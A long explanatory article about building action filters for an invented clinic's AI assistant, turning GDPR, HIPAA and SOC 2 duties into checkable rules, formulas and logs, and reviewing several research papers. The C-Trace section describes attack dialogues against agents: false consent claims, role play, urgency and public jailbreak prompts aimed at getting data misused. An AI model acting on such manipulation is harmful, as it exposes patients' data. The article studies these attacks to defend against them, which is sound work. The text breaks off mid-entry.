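The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area. The European Commission can decide that a country protects data adequately. For transfers to other countries, the clinic needs a safeguard such as the Commission's standard contract terms, except in a few particular situations.

```
RULE transfer_abroad
  IF   the call sends personal data to a recipient that the register
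       doesn't list as inside the European Economic Area
  AND  the register has no valid transfer basis for that recipient
  THEN block
```

An email address doesn't show where the recipient keeps its data, so someone has to research each regular recipient and record the country, the basis for the transfer and a review date. The Court of Justice has struck down adequacy decisions before, so the clinic should be able to switch off a basis for every recipient at once.

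The rule also misses patient data sent in the prompt if the language model runs on servers outside the area, because this transfer happens before the model proposes any tool call. The clinic has to deal with that when it chooses a model provider.

### C-Trace

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, a monitor that checks consent, purpose, minimisation and erasure while an agent works. C-Trace records each step as one of six types of event: a user message, an assistant message, a tool call, a tool result, a consent or an erasure. It then labels the event with the types of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves, taking the purposes mainly from a purpose binding. Only the application's own consent mechanism can create a consent event, so if a user writes "I already consented to marketing yesterday", C-Trace records only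 a user message.

In its four rules, $e_i$ is the i-th event, $C(e_i)$ is the set of data types in it, and $\Pi(e_i)$ is the set of its purposes. The consent rule is:

$$\forall i,\; c \in C(e_i),\; \pi \in \Pi(e_i): \; \mathrm{processes}(e_i, c) \wedge \pi \notin \mathrm{LegInt} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists j < i: \; e_j = \mathrm{Consent}(\cdot, \pi, \top)$$

The formula requires a consent event for a purpose before any event that processes personal data for that purpose. Purposes in the set LegInt, which the organisation justifies by its legitimate interests, are exempt. The formula doesn't check whose consent it is or whether the person later withdrew it. That may not matter in a short chat with one customer, but the clinic's assistant handles many patients and would need the stricter `newsletter_consent`.

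The purpose rule requires that the policy declares every purpose of every event:

$$\forall i,\; \pi \in \Pi(e_i): \; \pi \in \mathrm{Declared}$$

Under the minimisation rule, a tool call may contain only data that at least one of its purposes needs:

$$\forall i: \; e_i = \mathrm{ToolCall}(\cdot) \;\Rightarrow\; C(e_i) \subseteq \bigcup_{\pi \in \Pi(e_i)} \mathrm{necessary}(\pi)$$

This has a loophole. If a call serves both care and marketing, and the patient has agreed to both, the call can contain her medical file because care needs it. Giving each tool a single purpose closes the loophole.

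The erasure rule forbids any disclosure about a person s after an erasure event for s:

$$\forall i < j: \; e_i = \mathrm{Erasure}(\cdot, s) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\,\mathrm{discloses}(e_j, s)$$

It doesn't check that anyone has deleted the data, so the clinic would still need the daily job.

When an event breaks a rule, C-Trace blocks it or, where the policy allows, removes the surplus data and checks the event again. The checks took about two microseconds per event.

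### The attack tests

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on agents for a shop, an airline, medical records and opening bank accounts. The bank agent processed data under the bank's legal duty to check customers' identities, and the others relied on consent. The researchers ran 400 attack dialogues against each agent, 100 for each rule. Each attack used a false claim that the user had consented, a request to use data for an undeclared purpose such as analytics, data the task didn't need, or a question about someone whose data had been erased.

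A program created half of the dialogues by rewording a few basic requests with role play, urgency or legal language. The other half opened with a prompt from a public collection of attacks and then named the tool to call. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and did not refuse requests, so the results measure what each filter catches, not how often a normal agent would break the law.

C-Trace was compared with Presidio and with a keyword filter that blocked every call containing payment details, birth dates, identity numbers or health data. The table shows the total number of successful attacks across the four agents.

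| Filter | False consent (of 400) | Undeclared purpose (of 400) | Unneeded data (of 400) | Disclosure after erasure (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 318 | 239 | 306 | 170 |
| Keyword filter | 313 | 197 | 0 | 163 |
| Presidio | 311 | 220 | 70 | 163 |
| C-Trace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Presidio did well at detecting unneeded data, which it can find in a single message. It missed almost all the other violations because they depend on what the user agreed to earlier, what is in the policy, or whether someone asked for erasure. For example, an email address in a marketing message doesn't show whether the user consented.

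The keyword filter stopped every attack with unneeded data, but it also blocked 98% of ordinary requests to the bank's agent and all of a second set of legitimate requests chosen to look suspicious. A bank can't open an account without a birth date and an identity number. Presidio blocked at most 2% of legitimate requests to any agent, and C-Trace blocked none.

Kahani and colleagues also wrote the rules in two other policy languages, and all versions gave the same verdicts on every run they compared. This is good evidence that the code follows the formulas, but the formulas may not match the law. To test that, they gave GPT-4o-mini the text of the GDPR articles and asked it to judge 251 of the violations. It agreed with the rules on 100% of the erasure cases, 99% of the cases about unneeded data, 91% about purpose and 71% about consent.

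They attribute the low figure to real ambiguity about when a message sent through a customer-support channel requires consent. A small model is unreliable on legal questions, so some of its disagreements may be mistakes. Even so, a company should ask a lawyer before it blocks messages under a reading of consent that the model disagreed with in nearly 30% of cases.

### What happens when the detector misses data

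C-Trace got its perfect score with a detector that was assumed to find every type of personal data in every event. This makes the score almost automatic, since the monitor and the test apply the same policy to the same facts. Kahani and colleagues therefore made the detector randomly miss 10%, 25% or 50% of the data types. The ranges show the lowest and highest results among the four agents, counting only attacks that would have succeeded without a monitor. For the last column, the detector wrongly added data types at the same rates.

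| Detector errors | False consent | Undeclared purpose | Unneeded data | Disclosure after erasure | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–10% | 0% | 2–3% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 0% | 8–24% | 12–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 0% | 20–45% | 16–60% | 0–54% |

Kahani and colleagues call the 10% rate realistic, but it is probably optimistic for a clinic, because even the best detector in the *REDACT* tests missed more than 20% of the most sensitive data. Real detectors also tend to miss the same kind of text repeatedly, so an attacker who finds a gap can keep using it.

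The purpose rule was unaffected because it never uses the detector's results. Other rules can avoid the detector too. C-Trace checks consent only if it finds personal data in the call. But a newsletter always goes to a person, so `newsletter_consent` applies to every call of the tool. For erasure, the clinic can match the patient number instead of searching the text. The clinic then needs the detector only for free text, and can block or escalate uncertain cases there.

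### Decisions a person has to make first

Some GDPR duties require a judgement that no rule can make. A person can often make that judgement in advance for a whole class of actions and record it in a field that the filter checks.

| Judgement | What a person records | What the filter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis (Article 6) | The basis for each purpose | The purpose has an approved basis |
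| Legitimate interests (Article 6(1)(f)) | The result of the balancing test, its scope and a review date | The call is within the scope, the date hasn't passed and the person hasn't objected |
| Necessity (Articles 5 and 6) | The data each purpose needs | The call contains nothing else |
| Fairness (Article 5(1)(a)) | A review of how the use affects people | The review is still current |
| Exceptions to erasure (Article 17(3)) | The reason, the permitted purposes and an end date | The call serves one of those purposes |
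| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Which tools can significantly affect someone | An authorised person has approved the call |

*Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing* (Kokash, Belloum and Grosso, 2026) uses a similar method for medical research across several hospitals. Before a project starts, researchers fill in a form with its purpose, the data it needs, how sensitive the data is and how they will protect it. Software can then use the answers to set up access rules.

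A filter can't predict the consequences of choosing a particular lawful basis. If the Dublin branch relied on consent to use patients' data for treatment, a patient could withdraw it halfway through a course of infusions and stop her doctor from using her file. The branch would probably do better to rely on its contract with the patient or another basis, together with the GDPR's separate condition for using health data in medical care. Hublet, Basin and Krstić's software logs each claimed legal ground without checking it, because they don't think the check can be automated.

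Legitimate interests require the clinic to weigh its own reasons against the interests and rights of the people affected. Suppose it wants to look for staff who open files without a good reason. The privacy officer could record this decision:

```json
{
  "purpose": "staff_misuse_checks",
  "lawful_basis": "legitimate_interests",
  "reason": "Find staff who open files they do not need",
  "data": ["staff_id", "lookup_time"],
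  "approved_by": "privacy_officer",
  "review_by": "2027-04-01"
}
```

The filter can then block the check if it runs after 1 April 2027 or uses any other data, but the filter can't determine whether the balance was right.

The people affected may also object. The formula that Arfelt and colleagues wrote for this let an organisation override an objection by claiming the same ground again. Hublet, Basin and Krstić closed this loophole by making every objection permanent, which is stricter than Article 21, where an organisation may continue if it can show compelling reasons. The clinic could block the use as soon as someone objects and let only the privacy officer lift the block, with a written reason.

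Necessity and fairness are harder to settle permanently. The clinic can list a treatment code as necessary for billing, but an unusual claim may need more data and a simple refund may need less. It can also approve a scheduling tool after a fairness review, but the tool may later start giving older patients worse appointments. No single call would show this, so the clinic has to compare results across patients periodically and withdraw the approval if necessary.

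Article 17(3) lists exceptions to the duty to erase data, including legal obligations, public health, certain research and legal claims. Kahani and colleagues suggest exemptions for audits, fraud prevention and security. Article 17(3) doesn't name these, so a lawyer would have to fit each one to a listed exception. The exemption should also be narrow. If the law requires the clinic to keep a patient's file for several years, the filter can allow her doctor or a court to receive it and still block the newsletter.

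Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone as a patient would probably count, while moving an appointment by ten minutes would not. The clinic can flag the tools used for significant decisions and send every call to those tools to a human reviewer. But the filter records only that the reviewer pressed "approve". If a reviewer approves 200 refusals in ten minutes, a regulator may well conclude that the model made the decisions, so the clinic should also check how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the model.

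### Asking a model about each article

A language model can help with judgements that nobody has made in advance. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks the model about each relevant provision in turn, rather than whether a situation is legal, and the model can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". Fixed rules then combine the answers, with special conditions such as those for health data taking priority over general principles.

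The test used 628 GDPR cases, 478 of which are labeled as prohibited in the benchmark. A program that always answered "prohibited" would therefore be right 76% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy when asked directly | Accuracy with ContextLens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.6% | 81.9% |
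| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.4% | 80.9% |

Of the eight models tested, only Llama did better on the GDPR with ContextLens. The method's large gains were on the EU's AI Act. These models are no longer the newest, but the results are a reason not to assume that splitting a legal question into smaller ones will improve the answer.

In one failure, Microsoft had updated its privacy policy and informed its users, which the benchmark labels as permitted. Gemini found no consent or legal obligation and could not determine whether a contract made the processing necessary. The rules returned "prohibited" because none of these answers established a lawful basis. Li and colleagues think the label may be wrong, because the description leaves out too much to decide.

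Three models each found at least one missing fact in more than 98% of the GDPR cases, averaging about five to seven per case. For the clinic, these "not sure" answers are probably more useful than the verdicts. When the clinic plans a new tool, it could run a description of it through ContextLens and have the privacy officer turn each missing fact into a field.

### Checking an agent against its privacy policy

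*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) compares an agent's behaviour with its provider's published privacy policy. Several language models read the policy and extract five fields for each type of data: the type itself, how the agent collects it, what for, who receives it and how long the provider keeps it. The tool keeps only entries that enough models agree on. If four models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, an entry with three votes has about a 94% chance of being correct. Models that learned from similar text often make the same mistakes, so the real figure is probably lower.

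While the agent works, Presidio marks personal data in its messages and tool calls, and simple state machines compare each use with the policy. For example, if the agent sends an email address to Gmail, the state machines check whether the policy allows that type of data to go to that recipient.

The check on purpose is much weaker. Privacy policies often state vague purposes such as "to improve our services", so AudAgent only distinguishes between relevant and irrelevant data, and counts data as relevant if it appears again later in the task. An agent that copied a diagnosis into an unnecessary tool call would make the diagnosis count as relevant. A purpose binding would catch this if the tool's purpose didn't permit health data.

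Its storage check covers only data that passes through the agent. A timer starts when the agent first collects a piece of data, and the tool compares the elapsed time with the policy's limit whenever the data appears again. If a provider keeps a patient's address for ten years and the agent never uses it, the tool will not detect a violation.

A provider can also break the law while following its own policy. Zheng, Chen and Hu found that many policies did not explicitly protect social security numbers, and that agents running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek did not refuse to process these numbers through outside tools. AudAgent therefore blocks them even when the policy allows them.

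## Turning HIPAA rules into checks

The Privacy Rule, the part of HIPAA's regulations that governs who may use and receive PHI, forbids any use or disclosure that it does not permit or require. A filter can apply the same structure by blocking actions by default and allowing only those that meet the conditions of a listed permission. But many of these conditions are hard to check because the action record doesn't contain the facts they depend on. Most depend on why someone wants the information, and some depend on what a professional believes.

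### What HIPAA permits

The invented clinic must give patients their own records on request, and must give records to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) when HHS investigates whether the clinic complies with HIPAA. The other grounds permit disclosure but don't require it.

| Ground | Example | Fact it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Another doctor needs test results | Whether the recipient is treating the patient |
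| Payment | An insurer checks a claim | Whether the patient has an open claim |
| Health care operations | The clinic reviews the quality of its own care | What the data is for |
| Public interest | The clinic reports a disease or answers a court order | Separate conditions for each purpose |
| The patient's authorisation | An employer asks about treatment | A signed form that covers this data and this recipient |

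Under these rules, the email to Northgate about Dana Reyes's infusions needs her authorisation, because her employer is neither treating her nor paying the claim.

Some provisions restrict disclosures instead of permitting them. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, combined the two kinds in one formula:

$$\mathrm{maysend}(p_1, p_2, m) = \Big(\bigvee_i \varphi_i^{+}\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigwedge_j \varphi_j^{-}\Big)$$

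Under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, a message may be sent if at least one provision permits it and it satisfies every provision that restricts it. For example, the permission for treatment would normally let a psychiatrist send notes to another doctor. But psychotherapy notes require the patient's authorisation, with a few exceptions, such as their author using them for treatment. Without that authorisation, the psychiatrist may not send them, even though the treatment permission applies. Cedar combines its policies the same way, so the structure of the Privacy Rule carries over to it directly.

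DeYoung and colleagues counted 58 permitting provisions, 7 restricting ones and 19 exceptions in HIPAA. However, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the American financial privacy law they also translated, has no explicit permissions. It allows whatever it doesn't forbid, so a filter for that law would allow actions by default.

### Minimum necessary

Even when HIPAA permits a disclosure, the clinic usually has to limit it to the minimum necessary, the PHI reasonably needed for the purpose. It may send a whole file only if it can specifically justify doing so. The standard doesn't apply to disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or to patients who ask for their own data.

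Code can't work out what data a purpose requires, but HIPAA lets the clinic follow a standard protocol for routine disclosures and requires it to review others individually. A filter can therefore check routine disclosures against the clinic's lists of permitted data and escalate everything else.

In 2021, HHS proposed extending the exemption from the minimum necessary standard to care coordination and case management for individual patients, for example when an insurer arranges home nursing. The final rule, published on 19 November 2026, leaves the standard unchanged. According to National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, public comments persuaded HHS that the wider exemption would erode confidence in the privacy of health information and make people less willing to use the health care system. The clinic's lists therefore still apply when a request mentions care coordination,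 unless the recipient is a provider who needs the data for treatment.

### Translating the Privacy Rule into logic

Researchers have been turning HIPAA into formulas for two decades. In 2006, Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum published a logic based on contextual integrity for expressing privacy rules. DeYoung and colleagues describe the HIPAA part of that work as a proof of concept covering five clauses.

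In *A Formalization of HIPAA for a Medical Messaging System*, Lam, Mitchell and Sundaram (2009) translated three sections of the Privacy Rule into a restricted form of Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules. They tried the result in a prototype messaging system for a hospital's web portal. The restricted language could not express that something must happen later, so they left out such duties. A related project, Stanford's *HIPAA as Logic Program*, translates the regulation one statement at a time and shows the law and the code side by side, so a lawyer can check each step.

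DeYoung and colleagues added time, purposes and changing roles. Their HIPAA translation covers every requirement about sending information in the sections they formalised, but they left out sections that only set general goals. Together with their translation of the financial law, it runs to about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations.

A computer can't always evaluate a condition that has been written as a formula. Every translated HIPAA clause depends on what information a message contains. Nearly all involve a purpose or a belief, and about seven in eight use some other condition that the logic leaves undefined, such as whether a letter counts as a particular kind of notice. For these conditions, the formula contains a named placeholder, and a person has to supply the answer.

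They then estimated how much human work each of the 84 clauses would need for every disclosure:

| Work per disclosure | Clauses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20% |
| A little, by a trained person who isn't an expert | 30 | 36% |
| More, by a medical or legal expert | 37 | 44% |

The 17 clauses need no further work because someone has already done it. For example, a lawyer can approve a standard letter once for the clinic to send thousands of times. A job's design can also settle its purpose. If a hospital's information desk can only open the patient directory and only answers directory questions, nobody has to check the purpose of each answer.

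These figures are the researchers' estimates from reading the clauses, and they count clauses, not disclosures. A clinic that mostly sends files to other doctors and claims to insurers may need an expert for far fewer than 44% of its disclosures. An assistant that deals with courts and police would need an expert more often.

### One clause, line by line

Section 164.512(f)(4) of the HIPAA regulations lets the clinic tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects that a crime caused it. DeYoung and colleagues divide this clause into six conditions. Suppose the clinic creates a separate tool, `notify_police_of_death`, which fills in a fixed template.

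| Condition in the formula | What the clinic can check | Can code settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sender is acting as an organisation that HIPAA covers | The assistant belongs to the clinic | Yes |
| The recipient is acting as a law enforcement official | The address is on a list of verified police contacts | Yes, after a person has verified it |
| The patient has died | The patient's file records a death | Yes |
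| The message contains PHI | The template includes labelled fields | Yes |
| The purpose is to report the death | The tool has no other purpose | Yes, because of the tool's design |
| **The clinic suspects that a crime caused the death** | **No field holds this** | **No. Translation stops here** |

The last condition provides most of the clause's protection. DeYoung and colleagues point out that without it, the clause would let the clinic give the police information about any dead patient.

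A language model could read the file and estimate how suspicious the death looks. That wouldn't settle the matter, because the clause depends on what the clinic suspects and not on how likely a crime was. The clinic can add a field in which a doctor records the suspicion:

```
RULE report_suspicious_death
  IF   tool = "notify_police_of_death"
  AND  arguments.to is on the list of verified police contacts
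  AND  the patient's file records a death
  THEN
    IF   a doctor has recorded a suspicion of crime
    THEN allow
    ELSE escalate to the doctor in charge
  ELSE block
```

The filter can prove that a doctor entered a suspicion, but it can't check whether the doctor held that suspicion or had any reason to.

### Checking what the log can settle

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) turns this division of work into an algorithm. The algorithm takes a policy and a log, evaluates every condition it can decide from the log, and returns the rest as a smaller policy, called the residual. When new information is added to the log, the algorithm runs again on the residual.

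In the death example, five conditions are true and one is unknown, so the only question left is whether the clinic suspects a crime. If the patient were still alive, that one false condition would be enough to reject this ground without asking a doctor. A busy clinic should therefore run the exact checks first and send a person only the cases those checks don't reject.

The same method handles future duties. A hospital normally has to let patients opt out of its directory before listing them, but it can list a patient in a coma and offer the choice once that becomes practicable. This duty stays in the residual until the log records the offer. Because the law sets no number of days, the algorithm can't determine when the hospital is late.

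Garg and colleagues prove that their algorithm is correct and always finishes. If the log records every relevant action, the algorithm can enforce all safety and co-safety properties. Co-safety properties are requirements that can be confirmed as met at some finite point. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015), a later paper on encrypted logs, also allows a log query to return "unknown" where a table may be incomplete. Its logic can express all but one of the clauses that DeYoung and colleagues translated.

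A filter still has to return a verdict while the answer is unknown. DeYoung and colleagues recommend letting the access proceed and having a person review it afterwards, because a hospital can't make a doctor wait for approval in an emergency. That is reasonable when a doctor opens a file inside the hospital, but much riskier when an agent emails the file to someone outside, because a later review can't undo the disclosure. The clinic could allow its doctors' lookups and review them later, but hold any outgoing disclosure with an unsettled condition until a person has settled it.

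### Three requests to the clinic's assistant

**A referral.** Dr Osei's office asks for Dana Reyes's file. The clause on treatment requires that the clinic sends the data, that Dr Osei is one of her health care providers, that the file contains PHI and that he needs it for treatment. Only the purpose is missing from the record, and an open referral can stand in for it:

```
RULE referral
  IF   tool = "send_file"
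  AND  arguments.to belongs to a provider in the clinic's directory
  AND  the patient has an open referral to that provider
  AND  the file has no psychotherapy notes or other restricted records
  THEN allow
  ELSE escalate to a nurse
```

The minimum necessary standard doesn't apply, so the whole file may be disclosed. "Other restricted records" covers data that other laws protect more strictly. K&L Gates' *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026) notes that the separate federal rules on substance-use treatment records and stricter state consent laws still apply.

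The referral is good evidence of the purpose, but not proof. The rule would release the file if Dr Osei's office wanted it for a research project while the referral was open. An emergency department treating Reyes after an accident would have no referral, although HIPAA permits the disclosure, so when there is no referral the rule escalates to a nurse, who can answer quickly, instead of blocking the request.

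**An insurer's query.** Reyes's insurer asks for her "complete record" to settle a claim for four infusions. HIPAA permits disclosures for payment, but the minimum necessary standard applies to them. The clinic's table of recipients allows the insurer only treatment dates and billing codes while a claim is open, so the filter escalates any request for more to a person. The insurer may have a good reason, such as a dispute about whether the drug was appropriate, and the person has to judge how much of the file that reason justifies.

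If the insurer instead describes the request as care coordination, the filter should still apply a list of permitted data. The new rule confirms that insurers may use PHI to coordinate an individual's care, but the clinic may still refuse.

**A police request.** An officer emails to ask whether Reyes was at the clinic on Thursday 1 October and attaches what appears to be a court order. HIPAA has several grounds for disclosures to the police, each with its own conditions. A model could extract the names and dates from the attachment, but neither the model nor a rule can tell from the text alone whether a judge signed it. The filter should therefore escalate every police request. If the privacy officer approves this one, the decision becomes a record that code can enforce:

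```json
{
  "recipient": "j.malone@police.example",
  "ground": "court_order",
  "patient_id": "P-1043",
  "data": ["attendance_2026-10-01"],
  "approved_by": "privacy_officer",
  "expires": "2026-10-09"
}
```

The filter can then release that one fact to that one address until the approval expires. While the request is pending, the assistant should send the same holding reply it would send about someone who isn't a patient.

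Each such rule needs a note of its source, because the law behind it can change. From December 2024, anyone requesting reproductive-health records for certain purposes, including law enforcement, had to sign a statement that the request wasn't for a prohibited purpose. A filter could check exactly whether the statement was signed, but not whether it was true. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the requirement nationwide, as Mondaq's *Texas Judge Vacates HIPAA Reproductive Health Care Rule* reports. A clinic that had noted which of its rules came from that requirement could find and review them quickly.

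### When a refusal breaks the law

For the three requests above, a false block causes delay and annoyance. But when patients ask for their own records, a false block can put the clinic in breach of HIPAA, which requires the disclosure.

The clinic currently has 30 days to respond to a request. Under the November 2026 rule, it must respond as soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, and clinics must comply with most of it by 19 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026). The clinic can still extend the deadline once, by up to 30 days, if it gives the patient written notice within the first 15. If a request arrives on 2 August 2027, the response is therefore due by 17 August, or by 16 September with the extension.

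The timer has to start when the request arrives. Mayer Brown's *HHS Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026) explains that the 15 days include time spent verifying the patient's identity and obtaining records from a contractor. Discussing the file format doesn't extend the deadline, and a shorter deadline in state law takes priority.

```
EVERY DAY
  alert the records team to access requests open for 8 days
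  alert the privacy officer to requests open for 12 days,
    unless the clinic has sent an extension notice
```

The new rule also limits how strictly the clinic may check who is asking. Barnes & Thornburg's *New HIPAA Privacy Rule Speeds Patient Access, Expands Care Coordination* (2026) lists practices to avoid, such as requiring a government identity card when a date of birth or address on file would suffice. The clinic's `verify_identity`, which checks a date of birth and a postcode, is probably lenient enough to comply, but it may be too lenient to be safe, because a patient's husband would know both. Industry groups warned HHS about impersonation, but HHS adopted the limits anyway. A code sent to the phone number on file would stop most impostors and still let patients verify themselves from home, but the clinic would need an alternative for anyone who has changed numbers.

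Patients can also have their electronic records sent to a health app of their choice, if the clinic can produce them in that form. The clinic can't refuse just because HIPAA doesn't cover the app. The rule `outside_recipient` would escalate every such transfer, so the clinic should store the patient's choice of app as a field and add that app to the permitted recipients.

### Access and audit controls

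Two technical requirements in HIPAA's Security Rule, which protects electronic PHI, are directly relevant to a filter. Access controls must limit access to systems containing PHI to people and software programs with access rights, and each user needs a unique identifier. Audit controls must record and examine activity in those systems.

An AI agent can easily defeat the purpose of both. If the clinic's assistant logs in to the patient database with one shared account, the database log shows that the assistant opened Reyes's file but not which employee asked it to. The assistant also has the combined permissions of everyone who uses it. The clinic should pass the user's identity and role with each call, as the action record does, and check that user's permissions.

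DeYoung and colleagues distinguish the roles a person holds from the role they are currently acting in. A nurse at the clinic may also be a patient there. When she asks the assistant for her own test results, she is acting as a patient, so a rule that reads her role from the staff list would apply the wrong permissions. The staff system and the patient portal should have separate logins, and the login she uses should determine her role.

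The Security Rule also requires a procedure for accessing PHI in an emergency. A filter can let a doctor override a block by entering a reason, then alert the privacy officer. Someone needs to review the override log regularly, or staff may start using the override for routine access.

HHS proposed a major update to the Security Rule in December 2024 and published it in January 2025. The proposal, which includes stronger login checks, encryption and vulnerability scanning, is still pending. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government now lists it as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that the previous target was May 2026 and that the July 2027 date isn't binding. The November 2026 rule changes the Privacy Rule, not the Security Rule, although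 some descriptions call it a security update.

### A model that declares a report compliant

Some agent systems add a final step in which a model judges compliance. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether an insurer will refuse a claim and explains why. A coordinating agent calls four specialist agents and writes a report. Fixed rules then remove identifiers from the report, and a language model reviews the result against a summary of the Privacy Rule and a GDPR checklist. If the report fails this review, the system attaches a "do not distribute" warning.

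They tested it on 100 invented claims with a high risk of refusal. The draft reports contained 280 identifiers, and the scanners found none in the released reports. The model rated 98 of the 100 released reports fully compliant.

Of the 280 identifiers in the redaction test, 138 were insurers' names, 141 were claim numbers, and only one matched a pattern for PHI such as a phone number or a full date. The test therefore shows that code can reliably replace known names and numbers, but it provides almost no evidence about finding patients' details in free text. Rule-based scanners also did the counting afterwards, so they would have missed any identifier in a form their rules don't cover. In the worked example, the released report still mentions a knee prosthesis, a biologic drug and migraine, and a colleague might be able to recognise the patient from that combination.

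The 98 verdicts are even weaker evidence. The data was synthetic, no lawyer reviewed the same reports, and the researchers didn't plant violations to test whether the compliance agent would catch them. A program that always answered "compliant" would have approved all 100 reports. The results don't give a miss rate or a false-block rate for the agent. Campos and colleagues write that it doesn't establish legal compliance or replace human oversight.

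A better model wouldn't fix this, because the report's text doesn't determine who will receive it. In the example, the reviewer advised that only authorised staff should read the report and that nobody should share it outside the organisation. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't stop anyone from attaching the report to an email. To enforce it, the clinic would need a rule that checks the recipient's role and address each time someone sends the report. Campos and colleagues cite an earlier framework by Neupane and colleagues that comes closer to this, with attribute-based access control, automatic removal of PHI and an audit log.

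One of their smaller results also supports using fixed rules wherever possible. The prompt told the agents to avoid technical jargon, but only 23 of the 100 reports avoided it, and the researchers concluded that code would enforce this instruction more reliably too.

The review also comes too late to stop the system from sending claim data to the company hosting its language model. With real patients, the clinic would need a HIPAA-compliant contract with that company before sending the first claim.

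## What SOC 2 asks for and what a filter contributes

In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls, the safeguards it uses to protect its systems and its customers' data. SOC 2 has no list of forbidden acts, so unlike the GDPR and HIPAA, it can't make a particular email illegal. An action filter can be one of the company's controls, and its log can be evidence that the control worked.

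The invented clinic probably wouldn't need a SOC 2 report, because it treats patients and doesn't run systems for other businesses. But suppose a software company hosts the clinic's assistant and sells it to other clinics too. Before buying the assistant, a hospital asks the company for a SOC 2 report.

### The criteria and the company's own controls

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) calls its criteria for these reports the Trust Services Criteria. They fall into five categories:

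| Category | Criteria | What it could cover for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 33 | Who can use each tool |
| Availability | 3 | Whether clinics can use the assistant when they need it |
| Processing integrity | 5 | Whether refunds go through once and for the right amount |
| Confidentiality | 2 | Whether clinics' business data stays secret |
| Privacy | 18 | How the company uses, shares and deletes patients' data |

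Only the Security category is compulsory. A company adds others according to what it has promised its customers, as Fitzgerald explains in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026), a guide from the compliance-software company Secureframe. The hospital should check which categories the report covers, because a report on Security alone leaves out all 18 privacy criteria.

The company designs its own controls, and the auditor judges whether they meet the criteria. For each criterion, the AICPA also publishes points of focus, which are features the auditor may consider. The *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) says that applying the criteria takes judgement, and Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says that a company's controls don't have to address every point. Two companies that sell similar assistants could therefore write very different rules and both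 receive clean reports.

A SOC 2 report also includes a description of the company's system. The AICPA has separate criteria for this description, according to an appendix to a 2022 written statement on cybersecurity and health benefit plans (available on the U.S. Department of Labor's website). If the description leaves out the filter, the hospital has little reason to think the auditor tested it.

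### Type 1 and Type 2

Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* explains the two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a specific date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often several months.

Suppose the auditor examines the filter on 1 July, finds it well designed and issues a Type 1 report. If an engineer switches the filter off on 2 July, the report is still correct but no longer much use to the hospital. For a Type 2 report covering July to December, the auditor needs evidence from the whole period, so a week without the filter should appear as an exception.

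A Type 2 report is the better choice for a filter because it tests whether the filter worked over a period of time, and even a good rule gives no protection while the filter is off. The report covers only that period. If the period ends in December, the report provides no evidence about a rule that someone changes in January.

### Three criteria applied to an agent

McGladrey (2026) writes in *How AI Agents Impact SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that companies with AI agents must show that their controls and oversight cover those agents. The criteria most relevant to a filter are those on logical access, monitoring and change management.

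**Logical access** (series CC6 of the current criteria) is access through software, as opposed to through a door. The company could state the control as "Only records managers can export patient files" and have a program check the settings:

```
TEST export_access, every hour
  the only role that may call export_records is "records_manager"
  every user with that role is on the clinic's current staff list
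  every tool runs behind the filter
  the assistant cannot edit the rule set or the log
```

Each result is exact but applies only to the moment of the test. Someone could switch the filter off and back on between tests, so the system also has to log every change to its settings. The test can't show whether records managers should have such wide access.

**Monitoring** (CC4 and CC7) requires a log. The filter should write an entry for every proposed action, including the ones it allows. If it recorded only blocks, a week with no violations would look the same as a week with the filter off. Someone also has to act on the log. The company could promise that the clinic's privacy officer will get an alert within five minutes of each escalation. Code can check this by comparing the times of the escalation and the alert.

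**Change management** (CC8) applies to the rule set because a one-line edit can weaken it. Suppose a developer wants the assistant to email a new billing firm without an escalation and adds a line to `outside_recipient`:

```diff
  AND  arguments.to does not end in "@clinic.example"
+ AND  arguments.to does not end in "billing.example"
```

The new line lacks an `@`, so it also exempts `someone@fakebilling.example`, an address that anyone could set up. A second person might notice this. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* says that nobody should be able to approve or test their own change. The company should record who wrote each change, who tested and approved it, and when it took effect. New tools need the same review, and so do new models, which may propose untested calls.

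### A log entry that an auditor could sample

Here is an invented log entry for the email to Dana Reyes's employer:

```json
{
  "entry": 48211,
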